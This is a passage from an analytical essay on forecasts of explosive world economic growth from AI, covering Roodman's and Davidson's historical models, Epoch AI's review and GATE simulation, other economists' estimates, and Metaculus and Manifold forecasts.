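The 7.1% for 2019 is an obvious problem, since the world economy was growing by about 3% and still is. The model assumes the shortfall is due to chance and will end at once, so its forecast jumps straight to 7%.

However, the model's errors come in runs. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 it was between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Davidson calls the recent figures only moderately surprising, which is fair for each one separately. But if the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, the chance of four in a row below the 30th percentile would be under 1%. Picking out a run after seeing it exaggerates the surprise, but a lasting cause such as falling birth rates still seems a better explanation than luck.

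The starting point makes a large difference. If we ignore the shocks and the tiny decay term, the time for growth to rise from a rate g to 30% is

(1/g − 1/0.30) / B.

With B at 0.55, this puts the explosion about 20 years away if growth starts at 7.1%, and about 55 years away if it starts at 3%, the current rate. The lower starting rate alone delays the explosion by about 35 years.

Davidson built a second model, which he calls the growth multiplier model, partly to fix this problem. It works as follows:

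1. Divide history into periods in which GWP grew by the same factor. Davidson prefers a factor of 1.6.
2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period, and divide it by the rate in the period before. This ratio is the growth multiplier. If growth rose from 2% to 3%, the multiplier is 1.5.
3. Draw one of the past multipliers at random, giving recent ones a higher chance, and multiply the current growth rate by it.
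4. Calculate how long GWP will take to grow by another factor of 1.6. At 3% a year it takes 16 years, and at 30% it takes less than two.
5. Add the multiplier to the list of past ones and repeat from step 3. Adding it means that a run of slowing growth makes further slowing more likely.

Each period's growth starts from the last period's, so a slowdown carries forward. Allowing for this link between periods, called serial correlation, moves the median date of explosive growth from 2043 to 2084. Other choices of period length give delays of roughly 30 to 50 years. Davidson thinks this adjustment is too large, because his model never lets a slowdown wear off and he would expect some return to the older trend.

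The second change is to give less weight to old data, because farming societies may be a poor guide to the 21st century. The table shows how the median moves as that weight falls.

| Weight on 1820 data | Weight on 3000 BCE data | Median first year of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2084 |
| 74% | 49% | 2088 |
| 53% | 23% | 2093 |
| 38% | 10% | 2105 |
| 26% | 4% | 2130 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 2274 |

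Davidson prefers the third row and considers the last two unreasonable because they base a forecast for the whole century on about fifty years of data. Excluding those two rows leaves a delay of up to about 20 years. With his preferred weights, explosive growth has a 10% chance of starting by 2036, a 50% chance by 2093 and a 70% chance by 2200. In about 15% of cases it never happens.

The 2036 figure now looks too early. Growth would have to rise tenfold in ten years. The model allows this only because it can draw several of history's largest jumps in a row.

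Neither model includes any information about AI. Davidson suggests that someone who expects AI to leave growth unchanged for thirty years could hold growth at its current rate until then and start the model afterwards, which adds thirty years to the median. This uses the historical record as a guide to the ramp-up lag. The 55 years from 3% to 30% growth is much longer than the twenty years the tree allows between 2080 and 2100. But the historical pace depended on how fast human populations grew, and factories could produce AI systems much faster.

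### How far to trust the ancient data

Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For the earliest dates he assumes an income of $400 a year, roughly subsistence. Between the few dates before 1500 with income estimates, he assumes that income rose along with population, so much of the early series is derived from population data. This assumption fails for at least one well-known episode, the Black Death. Historians think incomes in Europe rose afterward because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. The population figures are also uncertain. Different authors' estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but mostly because the authors have copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

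These errors hardly change the forecast. Roodman shifted the whole series down and then up, changing the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 and the newest by about 1%. The median date for infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050 in one case and 2043 in the other. Any plausible version of the data has very slow growth in ancient times and fast growth now, and fitting the equation to that contrast gives a positive B.

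Dropping the old data altogether matters much more, as Davidson found when he refitted both models to shorter periods:

| Data begin in | Median explosive year, Roodman's model | Median explosive year, growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Roodman's model poorly fits the series that start in 1300 or later, so those dates could easily be decades off. Still, both medians fall after 2100 once the data begin in 1600. Including earlier centuries would make the medians earlier, but those centuries have the worst data.

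The deeper dispute is whether growth accelerated steadily at all. Ben Garfinkel, who set out his research on the premodern economy in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, has proposed that growth rose from a low rate to a high one in a single slow change between about 1500 and 1900. He also argues that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution. If he is right, there is no long record of larger economies growing faster, only one transition with its own causes. Davidson still thinks the feedback between ideas and population played an important part, but he accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

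In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested and rejected B = 1, the value earlier studies had found for population. He added that any B above zero still sends output to infinity, which is correct but does not answer the objection. A single jump from slow to fast growth would also produce a positive B, because the economy was larger after the jump than before it, so fitting the equation cannot distinguish a steady feedback loop from a one-off change.

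Some evidence for the feedback loop comes from outside the GWP series. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another and found that their levels of technology in 1500 were in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. If the order were random, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have come first because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

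Garfinkel's account would not rule out another jump. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate, and tentatively predicted that a new one would begin by 2100, with output doubling every two weeks or less. With only two or three past transitions to work from, his date is close to a guess, but it is also hard to be confident that there won't be another transition.

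### Forecasts from modern data

Most long-range forecasts by economists use data from after 1900, when growth in the richest countries has been very steady. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed peer-nominated experts on long-run growth. Each expert gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for average annual growth in world output per person until 2100. According to Davidson, the combined answers fit a bell curve with a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

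Davidson says that explosive growth would be more than 25 standard deviations above the mean of forecasts like this one. But that figure is for growth averaging 30% over the whole eighty years, which nobody is forecasting and which would make people more than a billion times richer. Ten years at 30% and seventy years at 2% average about 5.1%, which is less than three standard deviations above the mean. The bell curve gives a 0.3% chance of an average that high.

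Even 0.3% may be misleading, because growth that starts late may barely change an average. If growth were 2% every year except for a single year at 30%, the average would be 2.3%, well within what the experts considered normal. The survey did not ask about explosive growth, and it asked for no percentile below the 10th or above the 90th. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6%. An expert could still have given explosive growth a 9% chance without it showing in the answers, although Davidson doubts that any did.

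The experts also had little reason to think about it. The survey included growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about the longer history or advanced AI. On average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. Their answers are good evidence that economists did not expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence about how unlikely it is.

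Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson took a statistical approach. Their model filters out short-run movements such as recessions and follows the slow changes in income per person across many countries. Poorer countries tend to approach the richest ones over time, while growth in the richest follows

g(t) = μ + u(t),

where μ is a constant and u(t) is a deviation that can last for decades but averages zero in the long run. Davidson puts the forecasts from this kind of model at about 2% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of about one point. If we treat that as a bell curve too, the chance of an average of 5.1% or more is about 0.1%.

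That answer follows mostly from the equation itself. Growth can move away from μ, but it has no tendency to rise as the economy gets larger. Even if Müller, Stock and Watson had fitted the model to data in which growth was clearly speeding up, it would still have forecast a return to a constant rate. The model could produce explosive growth only if μ had been very high all along and a century of bad luck had kept growth well below it.

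Researchers at the think tank Resources for the Future later based projections to 2300 on this model. Climate economists need projections that long because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Over such a period, the average is an even worse guide to explosive growth, since ten years at 30% would raise average growth over 280 years only from 2% to 2.9%. Estimating the odds of an explosion requires looking at the individual simulated paths, and a model in which growth keeps returning to a constant will produce almost none that reach 30%. This makes little difference to the projections' usual purpose, which is to estimate the damage from carbon emissions in a world that grows much as it does now.

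### What a steady century can rule out

The last hundred years are strong evidence against reaching explosive growth through a smooth continuation of the old acceleration. For growth to rise smoothly from 3% today to 30% by 2100, B would have to be about 0.4. Running the equation backwards with that value gives growth of only 1.4% a century ago, but growth has averaged about 3% since 1900 with no such upward trend. A much smaller B, such as 0.05, would be nearly impossible to distinguish from zero in a century of data, but growth would then take 600 years to rise from 3% to 30%.

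The century of steady growth is much weaker evidence about whether some new development could restart the acceleration. The old feedback loop between ideas and population broke around 1880, so we can learn little from growth since then about what would happen if AI systems restored the loop. To judge that, a forecaster has to return to Davidson's and Jones's arguments about bottlenecks and machine workers.

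Economists have no convincing reason for growth to stay constant. In many models, it does so only if one parameter has an exact value. Growth explodes if the parameter is slightly higher and fades away if it is slightly lower. The most natural way to avoid this problem is to tie income growth to population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Other changes, such as a rising share of people working in research, may have made up the difference, but they cannot continue forever. Davidson takes this as a reason to expect slower growth if advanced AI does not arrive. He still gives about a 25% chance that growth of about 2% per person in the richest countries will continue until 2100 for reasons nobody has identified.

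### Nordhaus's search for early signs

Nordhaus has also tested whether an acceleration has already begun. In his model, computers and other capital get steadily more productive, and the effect on growth depends on how easily they can replace labour. If they replace it easily enough, capital's share of income rises towards 100% and growth speeds up without limit, though output stays finite at every date. An economy on that path should show early signs, such as a rising capital share. Nordhaus looked for such signs and concluded that the singularity, his name for the acceleration, was not near.

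Davidson did a similar calculation with a model in which research also uses capital. If new ideas keep getting harder to find as quickly as they did in the 20th century, capital's share of income would have to exceed 75% before growth could accelerate without limit. The share was about 40% when he wrote and had risen by around five points in twenty years. At that pace, reaching 75% would take another 140 years. Because of this result, Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth over the following twenty years, but not his odds for much later, since AI could make the share rise faster.

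The value of such tests depends on how much warning they would give. On a smooth path with B at 0.55, growth would pass 6% about 24 years before it reached 30%. AI that replaces workers could give much less warning. In the earlier example, robots double in number every year and match the human workforce in under seven years, and the capital share might look normal until shortly before then.

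## Epoch AI's review and its GATE simulation

Past growth is a poor guide to how an economy would behave once machines could replace its workers, so forecasts depend heavily on arguments about such an economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (a probability of 33% to 66%) if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

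The review's introduction gives roughly even odds that both the automation and the growth will happen, which would be an unconditional forecast. But its arguments concern only what follows automation, and its closing discussion gives the odds of explosive growth if automation happens, so the conditional reading is safer. Multiplying those odds by Davidson's 45% chance that the AI arrives in time gives about a 22% chance of explosive growth.

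Davidson's own conditional estimate is 60%, even though his tree uses a stricter test, in which growth per person has to stay above 30% for more than ten years. Erdil and Besiroglu require only a single year in which GWP ends more than 30% above its previous record, so they are more sceptical than the ten-point gap suggests. The two estimates are not independent, since Davidson gave feedback on the review and Open Philanthropy supported it.

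### Three routes to explosive growth

If AI can do every job, output in the idea-based models that Davidson favours approaches A·K. Erdil and Besiroglu use a more general version,

Y = A·K^β,

where A is again the level of technology and K the stock of machines. The exponent β is 1 if a second copy of every factory, with its own machine workers, would produce as much as the first. A shortage of land or energy would push β below 1. Technology improves at the proportional rate

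(1/A)·dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ)·I^λ,

where I is spending on research. A higher φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly (the opposite of Davidson's notation), and λ measures how much extra spending speeds up progress. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1.

When research spending rises by 1%, technology eventually rises by λ/φ percent. If output and investment rise by 1%, technology adds λ/φ percent to output and the extra machines add β percent. If these total more than 1%, each round of reinvestment yields more than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for this to happen.

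However, growth can accelerate very slowly. In this model, the long-run growth rate rises in proportion to Y^B, where B = (λ/φ + β − 1)/(1/φ + β). If β and λ are both 1, Bloom's ratio gives a B of about 0.24, less than half of Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55. Growth would then take 27 or 28 years to rise from 10% to 30%, and more than 120 years to reach 30% from today's 3%. Increasing returns would therefore not bring 30% growth this century unless something else first raised growth well above its present rate.

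A rapidly growing stock of digital workers could do that. Erdil and Besiroglu show that even with technology frozen, growth would settle at about

g = 1262·s·c^(−0.7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job. To estimate c, they assume that such a system needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices the chips would cost about $15,000 per worker. A saving rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, would then produce growth of 30%.

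That result depends heavily on the inputs. The table applies their equations at a 20% saving rate, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| The brain performs 10^16 operations a second | 6% |
| Every digital worker also needs a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| 30% of AI hardware and 6.5% of other capital wears out each year | 7% |
| Investment takes about three years to respond to new savings | 19% |
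| AI hardware becomes ten times cheaper | 150% |

The last row matters most over a long period. The price of this hardware was halving about every two and a half years, which would make it ten times cheaper in just over eight years. Better software could lower the cost further. But Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the calculation, because it leaves out so much, including the effect of huge demand on chip prices.

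Their third route needs neither full automation nor faster research. If AI becomes extremely productive at most tasks and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ),

where f is the share of tasks that AI cannot do. The number ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution from the exchange between Davidson and Jones. It is negative, and a lower value means that the missing tasks hold back the economy more. With f at 10% and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. Under the formula that Davidson used with Jones it would rise only tenfold, because that formula leaves everyone in their old jobs. Moving all the workers and equipment into the remaining tenth of tasks supplies the other factor of ten.

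A hundredfold rise could sustain 30% annual growth for seventeen and a half years, but spread evenly over fifty years, it would mean growth of less than 10% a year. It also requires an enormous number of digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million of them, at a time when the human labour force was about 3.6 billion. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments.

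### The nine objections

For each objection, they judged how likely it was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely (10–33%) |
| Land, energy or physical capital runs short | Unlikely |
| Some tasks take much longer to automate than others | Unlikely |
| Developers cannot make AI behave as intended | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
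| Research turns out to be harder than expected | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits bind | Very unlikely |

Governments could limit large training runs, ban AI from work such as medicine or law, or use copyright to keep data from developers. To prevent explosive growth, such rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they would. The computation needed to train a system of a given ability was halving every 9 to 16 months, a rate that would cut it a thousandfold in about 7 to 13 years. Regulators would have to watch ever smaller projects while the rewards for evading the rules grew. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to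 the 1840s, but smugglers still got the machines and blueprints out. This is good evidence that a country cannot easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals, but weaker evidence about whether doctors or judges can keep AI out of their own workplaces, which is the resistance Jones had in mind.

On scarce inputs, they begin with the historical record, in which growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming and met one major bottleneck, slower population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this estimate after looking at particular inputs. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2% of habitable land. Even if output needed energy and land in fixed proportions, it could grow by a factor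 of 50 or more. That would allow about fifteen years of growth at 30%, enough to meet even Davidson's test.

Machinery and buildings may be a tighter limit, because they take time to produce. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that top rate, though with AI helping to do the building. Absolute physical limits, such as the minimum energy a computation requires, are much further away.

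Slow automation is a more serious objection. If AI raised output ten-thousandfold over eighty years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that thirty to forty years is about the longest plausible time between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation, and that growth would be concentrated near the end because the last tasks limit total output. If AI took over 1% of all tasks each year and ρ were −1, then by their formula output would rise by 2% in the first year, by 11% when the share left to people fell from 20% to 19%, and by 31% when it fell from 8% to 7%. This reply works only if AI automates nearly all tasks. If it stopped with a tenth of them left, growth would peak at 21%. Tasks that need general-purpose robots are the obvious candidates to remain.

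Problems with alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could also leave some tasks unautomated. A company that can't trust an AI system will keep people in charge of important decisions or have them check its work, and in economic terms these are tasks that AI cannot do. If they made up a quarter of all tasks and were very hard to do without (σ of one third), automating the rest would raise output eightfold. That could support 30% annual growth for almost eight years if it happened quickly, but a slower rise would never reach that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think it quite plausible that numbers like these would prevent explosive growth, although they consider them pessimistic.

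They worry less about research becoming harder, because digital workers could multiply without any new ideas. But the table above shows how easily growth from adding digital workers falls short of 30% when one cost is higher than assumed. If research also progressed less than expected, falling prices might not make up the shortfall, since cheaper chips depend on research. A chance of less than 10% that this objection is right therefore seems low.

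Erdil and Besiroglu reply briefly to the remaining objections. People still pay to watch human chess players, but Erdil and Besiroglu think only 5–10% of tasks have this kind of appeal, which would leave room for output to grow more than a thousandfold. Electricity and computers did not speed up growth, but neither allowed an economy to produce labour by investing. As for the statistics, early estimates of GDP in rich countries have not been systematically too low, and counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Neither point answers Korinek's case, in which the AI economy booms while human consumption, correctly measured, barely grows.

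### From nine verdicts to one probability

Erdil and Besiroglu did not calculate their even odds from these verdicts, but it is easy to see what a calculation would give. Take the middle of each range, 21.5% for "unlikely" and 5.5% for "very unlikely". If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be

0.785^5 × 0.945^4 = 24%.

The ends of the ranges give 9% and 57%. So nine objections that each look weak could together make explosive growth improbable.

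They think that multiplying in this way exaggerates the danger, because the objections share causes. If large numbers of intelligent machines are less useful than the growth models imply, companies will invest less and automation will take longer. Governments will also give up less by restricting AI, and developers will feel less urgency about alignment. If the machines are very useful, they will help people get around most of the obstacles. Several objections also depend on a low σ, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

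In the extreme case, where the other objections can succeed only if the most threatening one does, the chance that all nine fail would be 78%. Even odds are about halfway between that and the 24% for independent objections. How closely the objections are linked therefore matters as much as any of the nine verdicts, and Erdil and Besiroglu had to judge it without data.

The arguments in favour could also fail together, because they share causes. If digital workers stay expensive, growth from their numbers alone will be slow, the temporary gain from automation will be small, and increasing returns will start from a low growth rate. The list also doesn't account for obstacles that nobody has thought of. Both points are reasons to stay near the middle of the 33–66% range, or a little below it.

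### How GATE works

The review treats the arrival of AI and its effect on growth as separate questions. In March 2025 Epoch AI released a computer model that calculates them together, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues describe it in *GATE* (2025). It runs in a loop:

1. Society invests in chips, and in research that makes chips and software more efficient. The result is more "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software.
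2. Some of this compute trains larger AI systems, which can do a larger share of all tasks.
3. The rest runs digital workers on the tasks that AI can already do.
4. Digital workers, people and other capital produce output.
5. Society consumes part of the output and invests the rest, which returns the loop to step 1.

Under GATE's default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. The share begins to rise when training uses around 10^30.5 operations and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in between adds about 15% of all tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Letting a system compute for longer on a hard task can make up for some of the missing training, up to a factor of about 300.

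The 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report, so GATE's dates are not an independent check on hers, although GATE also models how fast the economy would pay for the computing.

Output follows a version of the textbook formula,

Y = A·T^(1−α)·K^α,

where T combines the work done on all tasks by people and machines. The default α is 0.35, and ρ is −0.65, so tasks that AI cannot do still hold back growth. The modellers keep A fixed. Research can improve chips and AI software in GATE, but AI cannot invent a better battery or a new drug. This removes most of the increasing returns in the earlier review and leaves growth to come from digital workers and the gains from automation. *GATE* acknowledges that the omission may make its growth estimates too low. Letting A rise could send output to infinity, and the program that solves the model would then struggle to find an answer.

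Other modeling choices push GATE's simulated growth up. In the simulation, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest for the good of the average household. Software can do physical tasks without robots, and data never runs out.

### What the simulations show

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that with GATE's default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year when AI could do about 50–70%. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back for longer.

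These rates depend on how fast automation is advancing as well as on how far it has got. By GATE's formula, going from 10% to 30% of tasks automated would raise output by about half, assuming unlimited digital workers for every task AI can do and a fixed stock of other capital. That is enough for a little over two years of 20% growth. If the same increase took twenty years, it would add about 2% a year.

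Automation advances this fast in GATE because the planner spends so much on it. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than a hundred times the $200 billion that the modellers estimate companies spent on AI computing in 2024. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), calls some of the predictions unrealistic for this reason. The planner invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and under full automation much of that sum would go to AI.

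Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the model, because investment in 2025 is one of the model's few outputs anyone can already check. They also consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they are right, because world growth is still near 3% in 2026.

Epoch AI switched on three options together to see whether more cautious assumptions would change the results. One makes the planner count only a tenth of the benefit of research spending, since companies can't capture all the value of what they discover. Another makes investors unsure how far automation can go. The last prevents workers from changing tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three on, growth was about 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, similar to the peak rates in 20th-century East Asia. Growth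 still became explosive around the point of full automation.

### What the uncertainty option leaves out

GATE's option for uncertain investors models their doubts about how far automation will go, but it doesn't produce probabilities for the simulation's outcomes. In the cautious run, investors start out believing there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will reach 100%. Both possibilities look the same until AI can do 30% of tasks. When it goes further, investors learn that full automation is possible and invest accordingly.

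Full automation is always possible in the simulated world, and only the investors' beliefs vary. The 12% figure comes from the point when AI can do 40% of tasks, by which time automation has already passed the 30% limit that pessimists expected. A forecaster who shared the investors' initial doubts would have to add a second set of simulations in which automation stops at 30%, and give that set half the weight.

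The option also leaves the computing power needed for full automation at a single value, although the modellers consider anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations plausible. It does not vary the strength of bottlenecks or the fixed level of technology outside AI. Users can change many of these settings by hand, but each run still gives one path. To get odds of explosive growth, a forecaster would need to run the model many times with different settings, weight the results, and then allow for the chance that GATE has the wrong structure.

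Epoch AI makes a similar point in the model's documentation, describing the results as forecasts conditional on the assumptions, not its own predictions. It also warns that the program fails to find the best plan for some settings, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

Erdil, who began the project, does not expect the growth that GATE shows. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes him as saying that he does not predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. GATE can produce such growth with reasonable settings, but Erdil explains that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer, and there's model uncertainty". In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about twenty years away. In a joint interview with Besiroglu on Dwarkesh Patel's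 podcast, he gave a date of around 2045 for an AI that could replace a remote worker; Besiroglu was somewhat more bullish. On that view, a boom by 2035 would have to begin long before AI could do most office jobs. Erdil's doubts about the next decade are compatible with even odds of explosive growth this century.

Potlogea and Ho conclude only that the chance of growth passing 30% this century is neither below 1% nor above 99%. GATE supports this conclusion, since ordinary economic assumptions produce very fast growth over a wide range of settings, but it can't help a forecaster choose between 10% and 70%.

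### Full automation without explosive growth

Korinek and his fellow economist Donghyun Suh built a similar model in 2024 and got slower growth. They rank tasks by how much computation they require and assume AI takes over harder ones as computing power increases. Cunningham summarises their three scenarios. In one, there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, so AI never finishes automating them. In the baseline scenario for AGI, AI can do every task within twenty years and growth rises to about 18% a year. In the fastest, full automation takes five years and output grows about 19% a year, doubling every four years.

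So automating the economy four times as fast makes little difference to the eventual growth rate. This fits the earlier example in which growth depends on what a machine worker costs to build. Growth in both AGI scenarios would be far outside modern experience but would not count as explosive. A forecaster who found this model as convincing as GATE would have to lower the odds of 30% growth but leave the odds of passing 10% almost unchanged.

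In the baseline scenario, wages fall by about 85% once machines make labour plentiful. If anything like that happened, the political resistance Jones expects would probably be much stronger than resistance to earlier technologies was.

Most economists' models forecast far lower growth because they assume much less automation. Of the fourteen forecasts Cunningham lists, all but GATE's and Korinek and Suh's predict that AI will add between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The lowest is Daron Acemoglu's. He starts from an estimate that AI could help with 20% of tasks and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. Because his forecast covers a decade of limited AI, it conflicts with GATE's about the near future but doesn't show what would follow full automation.

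### Whether organisations can keep up

In GATE, AI takes on work as soon as it is capable and worth the computing cost. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology's abilities will. They still call advanced AI transformative, but they criticise the view, common among heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will remove these obstacles.

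Medicine is a good example, which Neely attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026). AI might find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Designing faster trials would require regulators, hospitals and patients to agree on a new process. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and counted all three as "normal" technologies despite their large effects.

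Slow adoption by organisations could either delay explosive growth or prevent it. Organisations might put off using AI and then adopt it almost all at once, perhaps when a few successful firms force the rest to copy them. That would lengthen the ramp-up lag, but growth would still be explosive when it came. Alternatively, each industry might adapt at its own pace, which would spread out the gains. If output took forty years to rise a hundredfold, growth would average about 12% a year.

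Kapoor and colleagues do not attach a growth rate or a probability to their view. The main reply is that people could build new companies around AI, which would not have to retrain staff or replace established routines. This seems plausible in software or finance, where a small firm can quickly serve customers worldwide. It is less plausible in construction, energy and health care, where even a new company needs permits, land and the cooperation of older institutions. These industries would have to speed up too, because world output could not grow by 30% a year for long without far more buildings and power.

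## Forecasting platforms on 30 percent growth

Forecasters who don't want to rely on one author's judgement can consult crowd forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold, two public platforms with questions on 30% growth. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. Manifold users trade shares in an outcome, mostly for play money, and the price serves as the probability. If a share that pays 100 units if the outcome happens costs 25, the implied probability is 25%.

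Depending on the question, these crowds put the chance of explosive growth this century anywhere from under 25% to over 50%.

### The questions and the answers

Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks for the chance of growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after such AI is developed. The answer was 58% in October 2025, almost the same as in December 2024, when it was 59%. But forecasters disagree widely. In December 2024, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 75%.

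Two other Metaculus questions measure time from the arrival of AGI. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* asks how long after AGI it will take GWP to rise 25% above every previous year. A negative answer means the growth comes before AGI. *Five years after AGI* asks for the world's "real average annual GDP growth" at that point.

The site also has a question that doesn't mention AI, on the first year in which GWP will exceed its previous record by 30%. Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of pages about AI, has the answer from February 2026. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* is about the highest growth in any single year of the 21st century.

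| Metaculus question | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 30% year within 15 years of human-level AI | 59% (December 2024, 166 forecasters) | 58% (October 2025, 174) |
| Years from AGI to the first 25% year | 4.0, middle half −1.9 to 14.8 (early 2025, 63) | 3.35 (July 2026, 69) |
| Average annual growth five years after AGI | 9.3%, middle half 3.4% to 20.4% (October 2024, 25) | 7.4%, middle half 3.4% to 11.6% (July 2026, 35) |
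| First 30% year | January 2055, middle half December 2035 to 2123 (October 2025, 114) | October 2059, middle half August 2038 to 2134 (February 2026, 114) |
| Highest growth in any year this century | 11.5%, middle half 7.2% to 76.1% (February 2025, 46) | 11.3%, middle half 7.2% to 28.9% (August 2026, 52) |

Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* is a series of markets with the same rules and different deadlines. To count as a 30% year, gross world product has to exceed its previous peak by 30% after inflation. In May 2025, 44 traders put the chance of this happening before 2035 at 25%. In July 2025, 19 traders gave 3% for before 2027, and 30 traders gave 45% in the 2043 market. A comment under the 2043 market quotes 36% for the version that ends in 2040.

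### An implied curve

Combining the Metaculus answers about AGI gives an unconditional forecast that can be compared with Manifold's prices. In October 2025, the median Metaculus date for AGI was June 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045. By July 2026, the median had moved to November 2030. A lognormal curve fits both forecasts closely and gives a probability of AGI arriving in each year.

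Multiplying by 58% gives the chance that a year of 30% growth follows within 15 years of AGI, but not when in that period it comes, so the table shows a range. For the lower figure, the 30% year is assumed to be equally likely at any point in the 15 years. For the higher figure, it is assumed to come 3.4 years after AGI, which is about the median forecast for the gap between AGI and the first year of 25% growth.

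| 30% year before | Implied by AGI dates of October 2025 | Implied by AGI dates of July 2026 | Manifold, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | under 1% | under 1% | 3% |
| 2035 | 12–25% | 14–32% | 25% |
| 2040 | 23–35% | 29–43% | 36% |
| 2043 | 31–39% | 38–46% | 45% |
| 2050 | 41–44% | 48–51% | no price |

Manifold's prices are close to the top of the range implied by the October 2025 AGI dates for 2035 and 2040, and a little above it for 2043. They fall inside the range implied by the newer AGI dates. Metaculus forecasts of the first year with 30% growth also fit. In October 2025, forecasters there gave a 25% chance of such a year by the end of 2035 and a 50% chance by January 2055, while that month's AGI dates imply 14–27% and 44–47%.

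The two methods diverge after the middle of the century. The implied curve cannot exceed 58%, but the forecast on the direct question was 75% by 2123. The extra 17 points would have to come from growth that starts more than 15 years after human-level AI, or without it.

The agreement up to 2050 also depends on using a conditional probability of 58% for everyone. The middle half of forecasters ranges from 25% to 75%. With the July 2026 AGI dates, a forecaster at 25% would get a 16–20% chance by 2043, and one at 75% would get 49–60%.

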